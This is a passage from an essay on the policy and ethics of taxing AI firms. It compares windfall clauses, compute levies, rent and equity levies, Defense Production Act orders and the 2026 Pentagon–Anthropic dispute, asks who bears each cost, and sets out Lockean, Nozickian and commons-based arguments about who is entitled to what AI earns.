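|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have a duty to work? | No | Not formally, but she may have no other way to pay | Yes |
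| May she stop? | Yes | Yes, but the debt continues | No |
| Does she owe the same whatever she earns? | No | Yes | She owes labour, not money |
| Does the state choose what she makes? | No | No | Yes |

Filling in a tax return is a little work for the state, but it would be unreasonable to call it conscription. A homeowner owes property tax even in a year when she earns nothing, though she can sell the house. A researcher who owes an endowment tax, which is levied on earning ability, can't sell her talent or get rid of it, so the tax follows her from job to job.

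The option to stop also has to be real. Marshall credits Otsuka with the example of a state that never punishes people for refusing an assigned job but withholds the resources they need to survive. They are formally free to stop working, but they would starve if they did.

For the AI proposals, the answers can differ between a firm and its developers, because a law may leave the company no choice but to comply while its engineers remain free to resign.

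### Schemes that take money or shares

| Scheme | Does the firm owe it even without a profit? | What ends or avoids the debt? | Does the state choose the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | No | Profit below the threshold | No |
| Compute levy | Yes | Switching off or selling the computers | No |
| Tax on rent | No | Profit no higher than the normal return | No |
| Equity levy | Yes | Handing over the shares | Not directly |

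None of these requires a developer to work or creates a debt she would still owe if she left to teach. If every researcher at Firm X resigned, the state would lose revenue but would have no claim on them.

The compute levy charges Firm X for using computers, so the firm can owe less by using fewer. It still looks a little like an endowment tax, because the firm would owe it even in a year without profit. A version based on the previous year's computing would be harsher. A firm that shut down in December would still owe money for the past year, although it could sell its chips to pay.

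A tax on rent could become more like an endowment tax if officials taxed the profit a firm could have made. Suppose Firm X gave hospitals its models at cost, and officials taxed it as though it had sold them at the market price. The firm would be in the researcher's position, unable to afford the less profitable work it preferred. This is less serious than forcing a person, because a company has no life to lead, but it would push the people who work there towards more profitable projects.

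The same problem could arise under a windfall clause that promised a fixed sum instead of a share of profit, and it would be more serious in a personal pledge. A developer who promised $5 million while her shares were worth $10 million might spend years paying it off if the shares collapsed in value. Like Dworkin's film star, she would be bound by a gamble she chose, and Dworkin thought there might be special reasons to forbid some such gambles. The 80 percent pledges by Anthropic's founders avoid the problem because the amount falls with the value of their shares.

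An equity levy requires no labour beyond the paperwork, but it can give the state influence over what the firm makes. Under Senator Sanders's bill, a public commission would vote half the shares. Its directors could press Firm X to build a tutoring system instead of a trading system. Engineers would then have different work, as can happen when a company changes owners, and they could refuse it by leaving.

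### Computing time and compulsory licences

Demands in kind (for a product or service instead of money) need more careful analysis. Suppose a law reserved 5 percent of Firm X's computing for public research. At present prices, that share would be worth $9 billion a year, the same as a 5 percent compute levy. The demand would work like a tax paid in computer hours, because the public's share would halve if the firm cut its computing in half and would fall to zero if the firm closed.

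A fixed quota would be different because Firm X could not simply close if it had to supply $9 billion worth of computing every year, whatever else it did. If it could buy the computing from another company, the quota would amount to a $9 billion bill. If it had to use its own machines, it would have to keep them running and pay people to look after them. Maryland's tax paid in oyster shells took shells from businesses that already had them, whereas an order to dredge for oysters would have been much closer to conscription.

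Under compulsory licensing, the state lets others use a firm's model for a set fee without the firm's permission. The developers have already done the work, and handing over a copy takes little more. They may still hate how the model is used, as when a researcher who refuses to work on weapons sees the army use her model to choose targets. But that could have happened without the law, because Firm X owns the model and could have licensed it to the army without asking her. Her complaint about how her past work is used is serious, but nobody is making her do more work.

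A licence that requires updates would also require new work. An obligation to hand over the model as it exists today ends when the licensee receives the copy. But if Firm X had to retrain the model for the licensee every six months, it would need developers to do work the firm had not chosen. It would have to assign its current developers, pay them enough to stay, or hire others.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

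The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, already lets the US government compel companies to supply goods. The US Code section *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require that contracts he considers necessary for national defence take priority over others. He can also require "any person he finds to be capable" of filling such an order to accept it.

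*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates the well-established uses of the Act from the doubtful ones. Agencies regularly use it to have their orders filled before other customers' orders. If Firm X sold computing to a bank and the army, the government could make it serve the army first. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks appropriate. The government used that power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so courts have had little chance to decide how far it goes.

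The biggest uncertainty is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't make. Some agencies have said it can, but the statute doesn't clearly give it that power, and the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A company that defies a valid order can face criminal penalties.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The pending bill it describes would further limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026.

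The Act's powers over contracts do not extend to "contracts of employment". The president can order Firm X to run a model for the army, but he cannot use this power to order an engineer to take or keep a job there. The exception may not protect a freelance developer, because her contracts may not count as employment and the words "any person" could cover her.

An order under the Act also differs from a tax because the government pays for what it gets, and Firm X might even make a profit on the order. Being paid doesn't make the work voluntary, since armies pay conscripts too. Taking a large share of a firm's profit and directing its work are therefore separate measures, and a government can do either without the other.

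Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11. The law took effect in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The facts here come mainly from the undisputed account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms covering the Pentagon's use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.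 Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) also reported the threat to use the Act.

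Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The government then excluded the company instead of forcing it to provide that access. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

The courts have since disagreed about the label. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. Both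 rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and leave open whether it could have forced Anthropic to remain one.

Such an order would have been much closer to conscription than any of the taxes, at least for the company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but an order would have taken away Anthropic's option to stop supplying it and would also have specified the product.

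How much work a Pentagon order required of Anthropic's developers would have depended on what it demanded. The two restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so if the Pentagon had wanted the same model without them, the developers would have had little to do beyond keeping the service running. Rozenshtein also considers an order to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards. That would look much more like a demand for a new product, and it might violate the company's freedom of speech if training a model counts as expression. It would also have required engineers to do the retraining. The Act would have let the government punish Anthropic for refusing, but an engineer who objected could still have resigned.

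## Does taxing firms and investors instead of developers avoid the objection?

The intermediary reply is the claim that taxing a firm, an investor or an owner of computing power does not conscript the developers who built the AI, because the tax gives them no new work to do. A tax on Anthropic would differ in this way from an order to retrain Claude, which would have given the company's engineers new work.

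Suppose Congress passes a 10 percent compute levy and Firm X owes $18 billion. If the company doesn't pay, the government can sue it, fine it or seize its assets, but it has no claim on any researcher who works there. The levy doesn't change her contract, hours or tasks, and she can resign without owing anything. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may find it very hard to resign, but that was equally true before the levy.

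The reply also relies on the developers' agreement to sell their work to Firm X for wages, on terms that made the firm the owner of whatever they built. Suppose a carpenter sells a table to a shop for $500 and the shop resells it for $800. If the government takes $60 of the shop's $300 gain, it takes nothing that belongs to the carpenter. This should persuade anyone who believes in free contracts, as Nozick did, because on his theory a fair sale passes ownership to the buyer.

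If that theory is wrong and developers keep a moral claim to the profits, their main complaint is against the investors, who keep most of the money regardless of the tax. Buchanan considers whether owners already take what their workers are due. If they do, a government that takes it from them and returns it to the workers in other forms is not obviously stealing from anyone.

However, who legally pays a tax matters less than it seems. Suppose the carpenter takes a job at $50 an hour. The government could take a quarter of her pay through an income tax, leaving her $37.50. Or it could charge her employer a payroll tax of $12.50 for every hour she works. If the employer won't spend more than $50 an hour on her, it will cut her pay to $37.50. Everyone ends up with the same money under both taxes, so if Nozick is right about the income tax, he is right about the payroll tax too. The intermediary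 reply therefore can't rest only on the fact that the firm legally pays.

### Who ends up paying a compute levy?

How customers and Firm X share the cost of the levy depends on how easily each can walk away. Economists measure this with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the amount they keep falls by 1 percent. For a tax on each unit sold in a competitive market:

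Buyers' share of the tax = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

This is because sales and purchases must fall by the same amount. If sellers respond to price changes three times as strongly as buyers do, the price buyers pay must rise by three times the drop in what sellers keep.

If the elasticity of supply is 3 and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers bear three quarters of the $18 billion, or $13.5 billion, and the other $4.5 billion falls on Firm X's side. The levy equals 4.5 percent of the firm's $400 billion revenue, so a service that used to cost $100 would cost about $103.40, and Firm X would keep about $98.90 of that after the levy. Sales would fall by around 3 percent, so the levy would raise slightly less than $18 billion.

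These elasticities are only assumptions, and others give very different answers.

| Situation | Elasticity of supply | Elasticity of demand | Customers bear | Firm X's side bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 3 | 1 | $13.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| The data centres already exist, so supply can't shrink much | 0.5 | 1 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Customers can switch to a foreign firm that doesn't pay the levy | 3 | 9 | $4.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

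A new levy would probably fall mostly on Firm X's side at first, then shift towards customers as the firm built fewer data centres. The formula also assumes many competing sellers, so a firm with few rivals may pass on more or less of the levy than the formula predicts.

"Firm X's side" includes investors, developers, other staff and suppliers such as chipmakers. The formula can't show how they divide the cost, but economists have studied how much of a tax on company profit workers bear through lower wages.

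### How much of a company tax reaches wages?

A tax on profit can lower pay slowly, by discouraging the investment that makes workers more productive. Link, Menkhoff and colleagues found in *Corporate Taxes Reduce Investment* that when German company tax rose by one percentage point, firms invested about 3 percent less than they had planned. A profit tax can also lower pay more directly if workers receive part of the firm's profits through their wages, because the tax leaves less to share.

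German towns set the rate of a local business tax, while the federal government decides what counts as profit and which firms owe the tax. This lets researchers compare similar firms that face different rates. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2013) uses 6,802 changes in these rates, nearly all of them increases. After an increase, firms rarely cut pay, but they gave smaller raises. Workers bore an estimated 51 percent of the cost, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 84 percent.

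The loss was also very uneven. Low-skilled, young and female workers lost the most, while highly skilled workers lost nothing measurable, perhaps because they could move more easily. Fuest and colleagues found no clear effect in firms with more than 500 employees, foreign-owned firms or firms with plants in several places, which may be able to shift their profits elsewhere. AI developers are highly skilled and often work for large companies with many sites, so these results suggest they would lose little. But pay fell more in highly profitable firms, so developers at a company like Firm X might lose more.

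American estimates put more of the burden on owners. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, studied state taxes using a model in which firms and workers can move, but not freely. They estimated that owners bore about 40 percent of the tax, workers 30 to 35 percent and landowners 25 to 30 percent. Landowners are affected because a tax cut attracts people to a state and pushes up rents.

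Critics pointed out that the model ignored how tax changes alter the mix of firms; a tax cut, for example, also draws in less productive ones. In a follow-up with the same title, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) corrected this and added census data on hiring and productivity. They now estimate that owners bear roughly half the burden, workers 25 to 40 percent and landowners 10 to 25 percent.

The most relevant study for developers is *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers’ Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026), which examines the large tax cut Congress passed in 2017. The law lowered the top rate on C corporations, which pay tax on their own profits, from 35 to 21 percent. S corporations, whose owners pay the tax as personal income, got a smaller cut. The study compares the two kinds among 49,235 firms, matched by size and industry. It estimates that 60 percent of the gains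 went to owners, 8 percent to executives, 32 percent to other highly paid workers and none to low-paid workers.

Workers near the top of a firm's pay scale, who earned about $171,000 on average, gained around $2,100 a year. The five best-paid people at each firm gained around $9,700. The whole increase went to people who had worked there throughout, while pay for new hires stayed the same. Kennedy and colleagues think this suggests that firms were sharing profits with established staff, not bidding for new workers.

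If a tax increase works like a tax cut in reverse, and staff bear 40 percent of the $4.5 billion on Firm X's side, they would lose $1.8 billion. That is 4.5 percent of the $40 billion payroll, or $18,000 for a developer who earns $400,000. This figure is rough, because the 40 percent comes from a tax on profit and firms may not respond to increases and cuts in the same way. Kennedy and colleagues also left out listed companies and firms with more than $10 billion in sales, and they measured effects only up to 2019.

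The German and American results differ most for highly paid workers, the group that includes AI developers. The American study probably applies better to them, because leading researchers have rare skills and can bargain for part of the profits. If so, developers would bear some of the cost of a compute levy, although customers and investors would bear most of it.

### Would a tax on rent reach developers' pay?

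A tax that falls only on rent, meaning profit above the normal return, should not change prices. If Firm X makes the most profit by charging $10, then $10 is still its best price when the government takes a fifth of the rent. Investments that were worthwhile before the tax also remain so, so the tax doesn't lower wages by making workers less productive. But developers might still lose if part of their pay is a share of the rent.

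Research on valuable patents shows how large that share can be. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) found that when a patent made a firm more profitable, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar in higher pay. Workers who had been there since the firm applied for the patent received 50 to 60 cents, according to the researchers' 2019 slides. Starting pay for new workers didn't change. Kline and colleagues think senior staff did well because they are the most expensive to replace, which is also true of leading AI researchers.

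A tax on rent need not reduce their pay. Suppose a researcher's work brings in $10 million of rent, of which she receives $3 million and the firm keeps $7 million. A 20 percent tax on the firm's share takes $1.4 million. The firm would like to recover some of that from her, but wages are deductible, so cutting her pay by $1 million would leave it only $800,000 better off after tax. In the simplest economic model of bargaining, these two effects cancel out and her pay stays at $3 million.

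In practice, though, pay may depend on what people consider fair. If staff expect a share of what the firm keeps after tax, they may accept less when the tax goes up. The 2017 tax cut fits this explanation better, because established staff received raises when their firms' tax fell. But that tax also covered the normal return, so the cut is weak evidence about a tax on rent alone. A well-designed tax on rent would probably reduce developers' pay less than a compute levy would, but they could lose much more through the shares they own.

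### Developers who own shares

Developers and investors are often the same people at AI companies, though the intermediary reply treats them as separate. Lichtenberg lists the seven people Anthropic counts as co-founders, all of whom still work there. They include the chief science officer, the chief architect, the chief compute officer and the head of research into how models work internally. Each co-founder owns about 1.4 percent of the company, a stake worth about $20 billion at the November price of $83 a share. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company.

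They also receive shares as pay. Each founder's total includes 639,500 restricted stock units, which are shares a company promises to hand over later, usually on condition that the person stays. At $83 a share, those are worth $53 million.

Ownership also extends beyond the founders. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. The new fund accounts for 5 percent, and the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their stakes for about 8 percent. The remaining 7 percent or so comes from employees' pledges and the shares the company adds to match them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock-market listing could let some employees sell shares they have earned.

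Suppose a founder who still writes code owns 1.4 percent of Firm X. A 20 percent tax on the firm's $90 billion of rent would raise $18 billion, and her share of the cost would be $252 million. The tax therefore falls on some developers as well as on outside investors. But her share depends on how much of the firm she owns, not on her work. She would lose the same $252 million if she resigned or worked twice as hard, and so would a retired teacher with the same stake.

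Shares given as pay are a harder case. Suppose an engineer joins Firm X for a salary plus 4,000 shares worth $100 each, and receives 1,000 of them at the end of each year. Just after she receives the first 1,000, an unexpected equity levy halves the share price.

| Shares | Value before | Value after | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for the year she has worked | $100,000 | $50,000 | Nothing, because she has already done the work |
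| 3,000 for the next three years | $300,000 | $150,000 | Ask for more shares, accept less or leave |

The levy has reduced what she can earn over the next three years, as an ordinary pay cut would. Her complaint about the past year is stronger, since she worked for a reward that the government then halved, but the levy didn't force her to do that work.

If Firm X still wants to offer $100,000 in shares to developers who join later, it can give them 2,000 shares at $50 instead of 1,000 at $100. A tax that people know about in advance therefore harms developers paid in shares much less than a surprise tax does.

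### Is a smaller raise the same as being forced?

Suppose government action leaves three researchers worse off. The government orders Mei to spend six months retraining a model for the army. Luis gets a raise that is $18,000 smaller because his employer, Firm X, now pays a compute levy. Priya doesn't get a job at Firm X, because the levy led it to cancel the project she would have joined.

Only Mei is commanded to do work she didn't choose. Luis bears a burden, and Priya has lost an opportunity. Priya may still be the worst off, since six months of dull but well-paid work could be much better than missing out on a career. People can be harmed without being forced to do anything, so a tax that conscripts no one may still be unfair.

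Someone who thinks that a worker with poor options still chooses freely can't easily say that the levy forces a well-paid developer like Luis to work for slightly less. Buchanan recalls a conservative economist who seemed to hold that view of workers. When a speaker on an economics panel kept saying that large farming companies forced labourers to work for less than the minimum wage, the economist angrily asked who had held a gun to their heads.

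A libertarian can answer that the two cases differ in how the options got worse. A government that takes a firm's money violates someone's rights, while an employer who offers low pay may not, and Nozick's account of force depends on this distinction. But even if the levy violates someone's rights, those rights belong to whoever owned the money. Suppose a thief steals a baker's van and the baker has to cut his assistant's pay. The thief has wronged the baker and left the assistant poorer, but he hasn't forced the assistant to bake, because otherwise every crime against a business would be forced labour for its staff.

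This argument doesn't work for the payroll tax, because that tax is on labour itself. For every extra hour the carpenter works, her employer owes another $12.50. But when Luis works through a weekend, Firm X owes nothing extra unless he also uses more computing. He probably will, since AI research involves running experiments, but the levy then resembles a tax on the carpenter's wood, which makes her work more expensive without charging for her time.

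The intermediary reply is therefore right about most AI taxes, because they don't require anyone to work and the amount due depends mainly on computers, sales or profits rather than anyone's hours. It isn't enough that the firm pays the bill, since a special tax on AI researchers' salaries would be much closer to what Nozick objected to, even if Firm X were the legal payer.

### Do investors have a complaint of their own?

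A tax on capital doesn't take the pay for particular hours of work, so Nozick's comparison with forced labour fits it poorly. Suppose a nurse saves $10,000 from her wages and buys shares in Firm X, and a new tax reduces their value by $500. She earned that money before the tax was passed, so the tax didn't make her work for it, and she would lose the $500 even if she stopped working.

She can object instead that the tax takes her property. She earned the money honestly and bought the shares at a fair price, so she may ask what right the government has to any of it. For Nozick this would be a sufficient objection, and it would also apply to someone who had inherited the shares and never worked. Taxing investors instead of developers therefore answers the charge of conscription, but it gives a libertarian no reason to support the tax. Whether the property objection succeeds depends on who is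 entitled to what AI earns.

Investors are more exposed than developers in one way, because leaving doesn't recover what they have already lost. A developer who dislikes the terms of her job can refuse to do any more work on them, so "you can always leave" is a good reply to her complaint about future work. But if an unexpected levy cuts the price of a share from $100 to $90, its owner can only sell for $90, because buyers already know about the levy.

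Investors know that tax rates change. Shareholders gained when Congress cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, and few people thought they owed the money back. Someone who accepts those gains has a weak complaint against a moderate increase, especially if Congress announces it in advance. The complaint is stronger against Senator Sanders's equity levy, since few investors who bought shares could have expected to lose half of the company.

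### Who agrees when a firm signs a windfall clause?

A windfall clause may not avoid these complaints, even though the firm agrees to it. The firm signs through its directors, perhaps after a shareholder vote. The people who eventually bear the cost may not have taken part in that decision, and some may not have been born yet.

People who buy shares after a firm signs a windfall clause have little to complain about, because the price they pay already reflects it. Suppose a share in Firm X is worth $100 without the clause, and the clause reduces the profit that investors expect by 5 percent. The price falls to $95 on the day the firm signs, so whoever owns the share that day loses $5. The next buyer pays $95, just as someone pays less for a house if the neighbours have a right to walk across the garden. If the firm later gives away $251 billion of a $2.4 trillion profit, she loses nothing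 she paid for.

Existing shareholders lose something, and some may oppose the clause. But when they bought their shares, they accepted that other people would make decisions for the company. According to Anthropic's securities filing, for example, its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. People who buy stock on these terms can't reasonably expect to win every vote, though they have agreed only to how decisions are made, not to each decision.

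Anthropic's new fund shows how much timing and terms matter. Lichtenberg reports that private investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May and June 2026. Anthropic announced the fund in October, so those investors didn't know about it when they bought, although the first 5 percent needed shareholder approval. People who bought in November could read the terms first.

Under those terms, however, investors can't know when they buy whether the board will enlarge the fund as the company grows. A windfall clause with fixed rates would be easier to agree to in advance, because it would set the amount by formula instead of leaving it to directors.

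Developers who receive only a salary have no obvious right to be consulted about a windfall clause, because the firm is promising to give away its own money. A restaurant owner can likewise donate her profits without asking her waiters. A waiter who hates the charity is free to look for another job, but the donation doesn't change his duties. A developer's consent would matter more if the clause changed her duties or reduced pay she had already earned.

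Developers with shares are in the same position as other shareholders. A new employee can consider the windfall clause when deciding whether the shares are good enough pay, but someone who joined before the firm adopted it couldn't. A firm that wanted its developers' agreement could hold a vote among current staff and describe the clause in every new job offer. Anthropic plans to give its employees a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, which is more say than staff at most firms get.

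A government couldn't use the same argument to show that people who invest after a compute levy have consented to it. They would also buy at a lower price and so avoid the loss, but that doesn't establish consent. Someone who buys a shop in an area where gangsters demand protection money also pays less for it, without accepting the gangsters' right to collect. The low price shows only that she isn't the one who lost money. The case for consent is stronger with a windfall clause, because the people in charge of the firm's money chose to make the promise. That advantage would mostly disappear if the government had threatened to cancel the firm's contracts unless it signed.

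### The schemes compared

For comparison, the table also includes a special payroll tax and an order to retrain a model. Its third column gives only the most likely answer. Gordon and Patel note, for example, that the cost of a token tax can spread across the economy when businesses use AI to make other things. Exempting businesses would keep more of the cost on people who use AI directly.

| Scheme | Who legally pays? | Who probably bears the cost? | Does anyone have to work? |
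|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The firm that signed | People who own shares when it signs, including developers | No |
| Compute levy | The owner, user or seller of computing power | Investors, suppliers and some staff at first, then mostly customers | No |
| Token tax | The firm that sells the AI's output | Mostly customers | No |
| Tax on rent | The firm | Investors, including developers with shares, and perhaps senior staff through lower pay | No |
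| Equity levy | The firm, in shares | Existing shareholders, including developers | No |
| Special payroll tax on developers | The firm | Mostly developers, through lower pay | No, but the tax rises with the work they do |
| Order to retrain a model | Nobody, but the firm has to supply the model | The firm, unless the government pays it enough | The firm has to get the work done, but each developer may resign |

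## Are developers and investors entitled to what AI earns?

Taxing Firm X doesn't force its developers to work, but its shareholders can still complain that the government is taking their money. To justify that complaint, they need a theory of how people come to own things, and many such theories start with John Locke. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke supposed that the earth at first belonged to everyone in common. He argued that someone who gathers acorns or ploughs an unclaimed field comes to own them by mixing his labour with them, as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others.

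A trained model seems to fit this account, because text, chips and electricity could do very little until developers worked out how to combine them. But Locke didn't think workers always own what they produce. He counted the turf his servant cut as his own property. By the same reasoning, Firm X owns what its developers build, and the developers own their wages.

Nozick's theory of ownership has three rules. A rule of acquisition covers how people may come to own unowned things, a rule of transfer covers sales and gifts, and a rule of rectification covers how to remedy theft and fraud. Under these rules, anyone who came to hold something through just steps is entitled to it, however rich it makes them.

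His best-known example is the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of money, and a million fans each drop 25 cents into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He ends the season $250,000 richer. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (Jankovic and Block, 2022) defends Nozick's conclusion that this wrongs nobody, and that a government could keep the shares equal only by constantly interfering with what people choose to do with their money. Firm X's customers also chose to pay it $400 billion.

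Investors can add that they took the risk. In *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, Kershnar (2005) argues that capitalists generally deserve their profits and losses because of what they contribute to the general welfare. Nozick's claim is different because it is about entitlement, and people can be entitled to money they don't deserve. In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) imagines an executive who signs a contract for €50 million, turns into a lazy drunk and bankrupts the company. The contract entitles him to the money, but he has done nothing to deserve it.

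The difference matters for the investor who backed ten start-ups and received $150 million from the only survivor. Nozick would let her keep all of it. Mulligan thinks people deserve a return on their capital but not rent. If the $110 million the investor needed to make backing all ten worthwhile counts as a return on capital, the other $40 million is rent and could be taxed.

Investors also aren't the only people who bear AI's risks. A shareholder can lose only what she paid for her shares, so if Firm X's AI did more damage than the company could pay for, the victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that society underwrites AI's risks without sharing in the gains.

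### Does income before tax belong to anyone?

The Chamberlain example assumes that the fans had a right to pay him the full 25 cents untaxed. Suppose the fair starting rules had included a 20 percent tax on payments to players. Then 5 cents of each fan's 25 would have been due to the government, and collecting $50,000 from the box would not break the rules.

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel developed a similar point into a theory of taxation in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Firm X could not earn $150 billion without courts to enforce its contracts and laws to stop rivals from copying its models, and taxes pay for those institutions. Murphy and Nagel conclude that income before tax has no moral standing of its own. People are entitled to what a just system of property and taxes leaves them, so they cannot object to a tax just because it takes some of their pre-tax income.

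This argument differs from the claim that successful people owe a debt to society, though the two are easy to confuse. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded factory owners that they moved their goods on roads "the rest of us paid for". Jankovic and Block reply that everyone uses the roads, including the fans who drove to see Chamberlain, so it is unclear why he owes them and they don't owe him. That is a good reply to Warren, and it also counts against a special levy on AI, because a bakery's vans use the same roads. But it doesn't affect Murphy and Nagel's argument, which would apply even if Firm X used no more public services than anyone else.

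A better reply is that governments protect people's bodies too. Without police, someone might steal a woman's kidney, yet nobody thinks the tax system determines whether it belongs to her. A right can depend on the government for protection without being created by it, and libertarians believe property rights work this way.

That may be true of a carpenter's table, but it is less convincing for a share in Firm X, which depends on legal inventions such as limited liability and copyright. Legislatures chose how long copyright lasts and what it covers, and they could have chosen differently. Murphy and Nagel therefore have a stronger case against Firm X's shareholders than against the carpenter. But their argument only removes an objection to a levy, and a just tax system might still not include one.

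### What left-libertarians would tax

Left-libertarians such as Michael Otsuka accept that people own themselves but hold that natural resources belong to everyone. One version follows the nineteenth-century American economist Henry George, who wanted to tax the value of bare land but not what people built on it.

Suppose a field is worth $1 million to farmers. A power company runs a high-voltage line past it, and a data-centre company then offers $50 million for it. The owner did nothing to earn the extra $49 million. A follower of Henry George would tax the field's rental value but not the data centre or the chips inside it, because people made those.

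A libertarian might answer that raw materials are worth little until someone finds a use for them. Sand, for example, couldn't be made into chips until engineers learned to purify it. George's approach partly allows for this by taxing what others would bid for the resource in its natural state, not what the chip earns. But inventions can raise that bid too, and inventors may feel that some of the increase is theirs.

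A tax like this would probably raise little from Firm X today, since bare land and minerals make up a small part of its $180 billion computing bill. It could raise much more in the future Growiec and colleagues model, in which software becomes cheap and income moves to the owners of physical capital. If land and energy then limited how many machines anyone could build, the owners of land and energy would collect much of what AI earned.

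### From Paine's fields to the enclosure of thinking

Thomas Paine made an early argument of this kind in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He thought a farmer owns his crops and improvements but owes everyone else a ground rent for the land itself. He proposed a 10 percent tax on inherited property to pay each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He presented these payments as a right, not charity.

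Some writers now extend Paine's argument from land to thinking. Anyone who can translate, write or keep accounts has been able to sell that skill. If AI firms own machines that do the same work for less, people keep the skill but can no longer live on it, much as English villagers could still work but had lost the common land they worked on. On this argument, AI firms owe everyone rent, which a government could collect as a charge on each gigabyte of training data and pay out as a basic income.

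But Firm X only offers customers a cheaper translation. It doesn't stop anyone else from translating, whereas a fence keeps villagers off the land. Nozick thought nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, because that leaves others worse off than when they could drink freely. He didn't extend this protection to sellers who lose customers to a new competitor. He thought a researcher who makes a new medicine from materials anyone can get may set her own price, since without her there would be no medicine. Firm X looks more like the researcher than the owner of the waterhole.

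Paine started from a broader principle, that civilisation should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. A translator who loses her job to AI can perhaps retrain, so she may still be much better off than she would have been without civilisation. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, she would have nothing to retrain for. The enclosure argument for a large levy is therefore weaker now than it would be if automation spread further.

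The proposed charge is also a poor measure of what AI firms take. A firm would owe as much for training on a gigabyte of spam as on a gigabyte of physics textbooks, and it would owe the same whether its model failed or earned billions.

### Are training data a commons?

Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, starts with the data. Paying some contributors is fairly simple. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whom image generators often imitated, could be paid through a licence for the use of his pictures. Adobe has bought short videos of people doing everyday things such as opening a door.

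Licences work much less well for everyone else, because one person's data are worth almost nothing. Furendal notes that most people who sell their data through companies set up for the purpose earn only $5 to $15 a month. Consent is also a problem. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008, under terms that gave the company rights to their answers. The company later sold AI developers access to those answers, a use nobody could have expected when many of the contributors signed up.

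Furendal therefore treats training data as a commons, a resource that belongs to people collectively. A collective claim avoids the problem that each person's data is worth little. Firm X could remove one person's posts and still have the same model, but it would have no model if it removed everyone's. People who have never published anything also get a share, because each generation inherits its language and knowledge from earlier ones.

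A sceptic can answer that data, unlike land, don't run out. AI firms that use them leave them available to others, just as a power station on a stream leaves the water flowing for anyone else who wants to build one. Furendal replies that the early firms had a unique opportunity, because AI-generated text is now filling the web, training on it may make models worse, and the publishers who paid for good writing are losing their income.

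The first part of that reply looks weaker than it did in 2024, because several companies have since built powerful models from much the same material. The point about publishers is better, because if programmers ask an AI model instead of visiting Stack Overflow, the old answers survive but fewer people write new ones. That is a reason for AI firms to help pay to maintain the commons, though that might cost them far less than a share of all their profits.

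Because Firm X sought out the data, it can't easily rely on Nozick's principle that people don't owe payment for benefits they didn't request. That principle might otherwise help it argue that people who published their work freely can't demand payment afterwards.

Li (2019), in *Data Ownership, Fraud and the Tainted AI*, also turns Locke's argument against AI firms. If mixing labour with justly acquired materials creates ownership, mixing it with unjustly acquired ones does not. A recent lawsuit shows how far this argument applies. Authors sued Anthropic for using their books, and the court held that training on them was fair use, which needs no permission (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The company still had to answer for downloading pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

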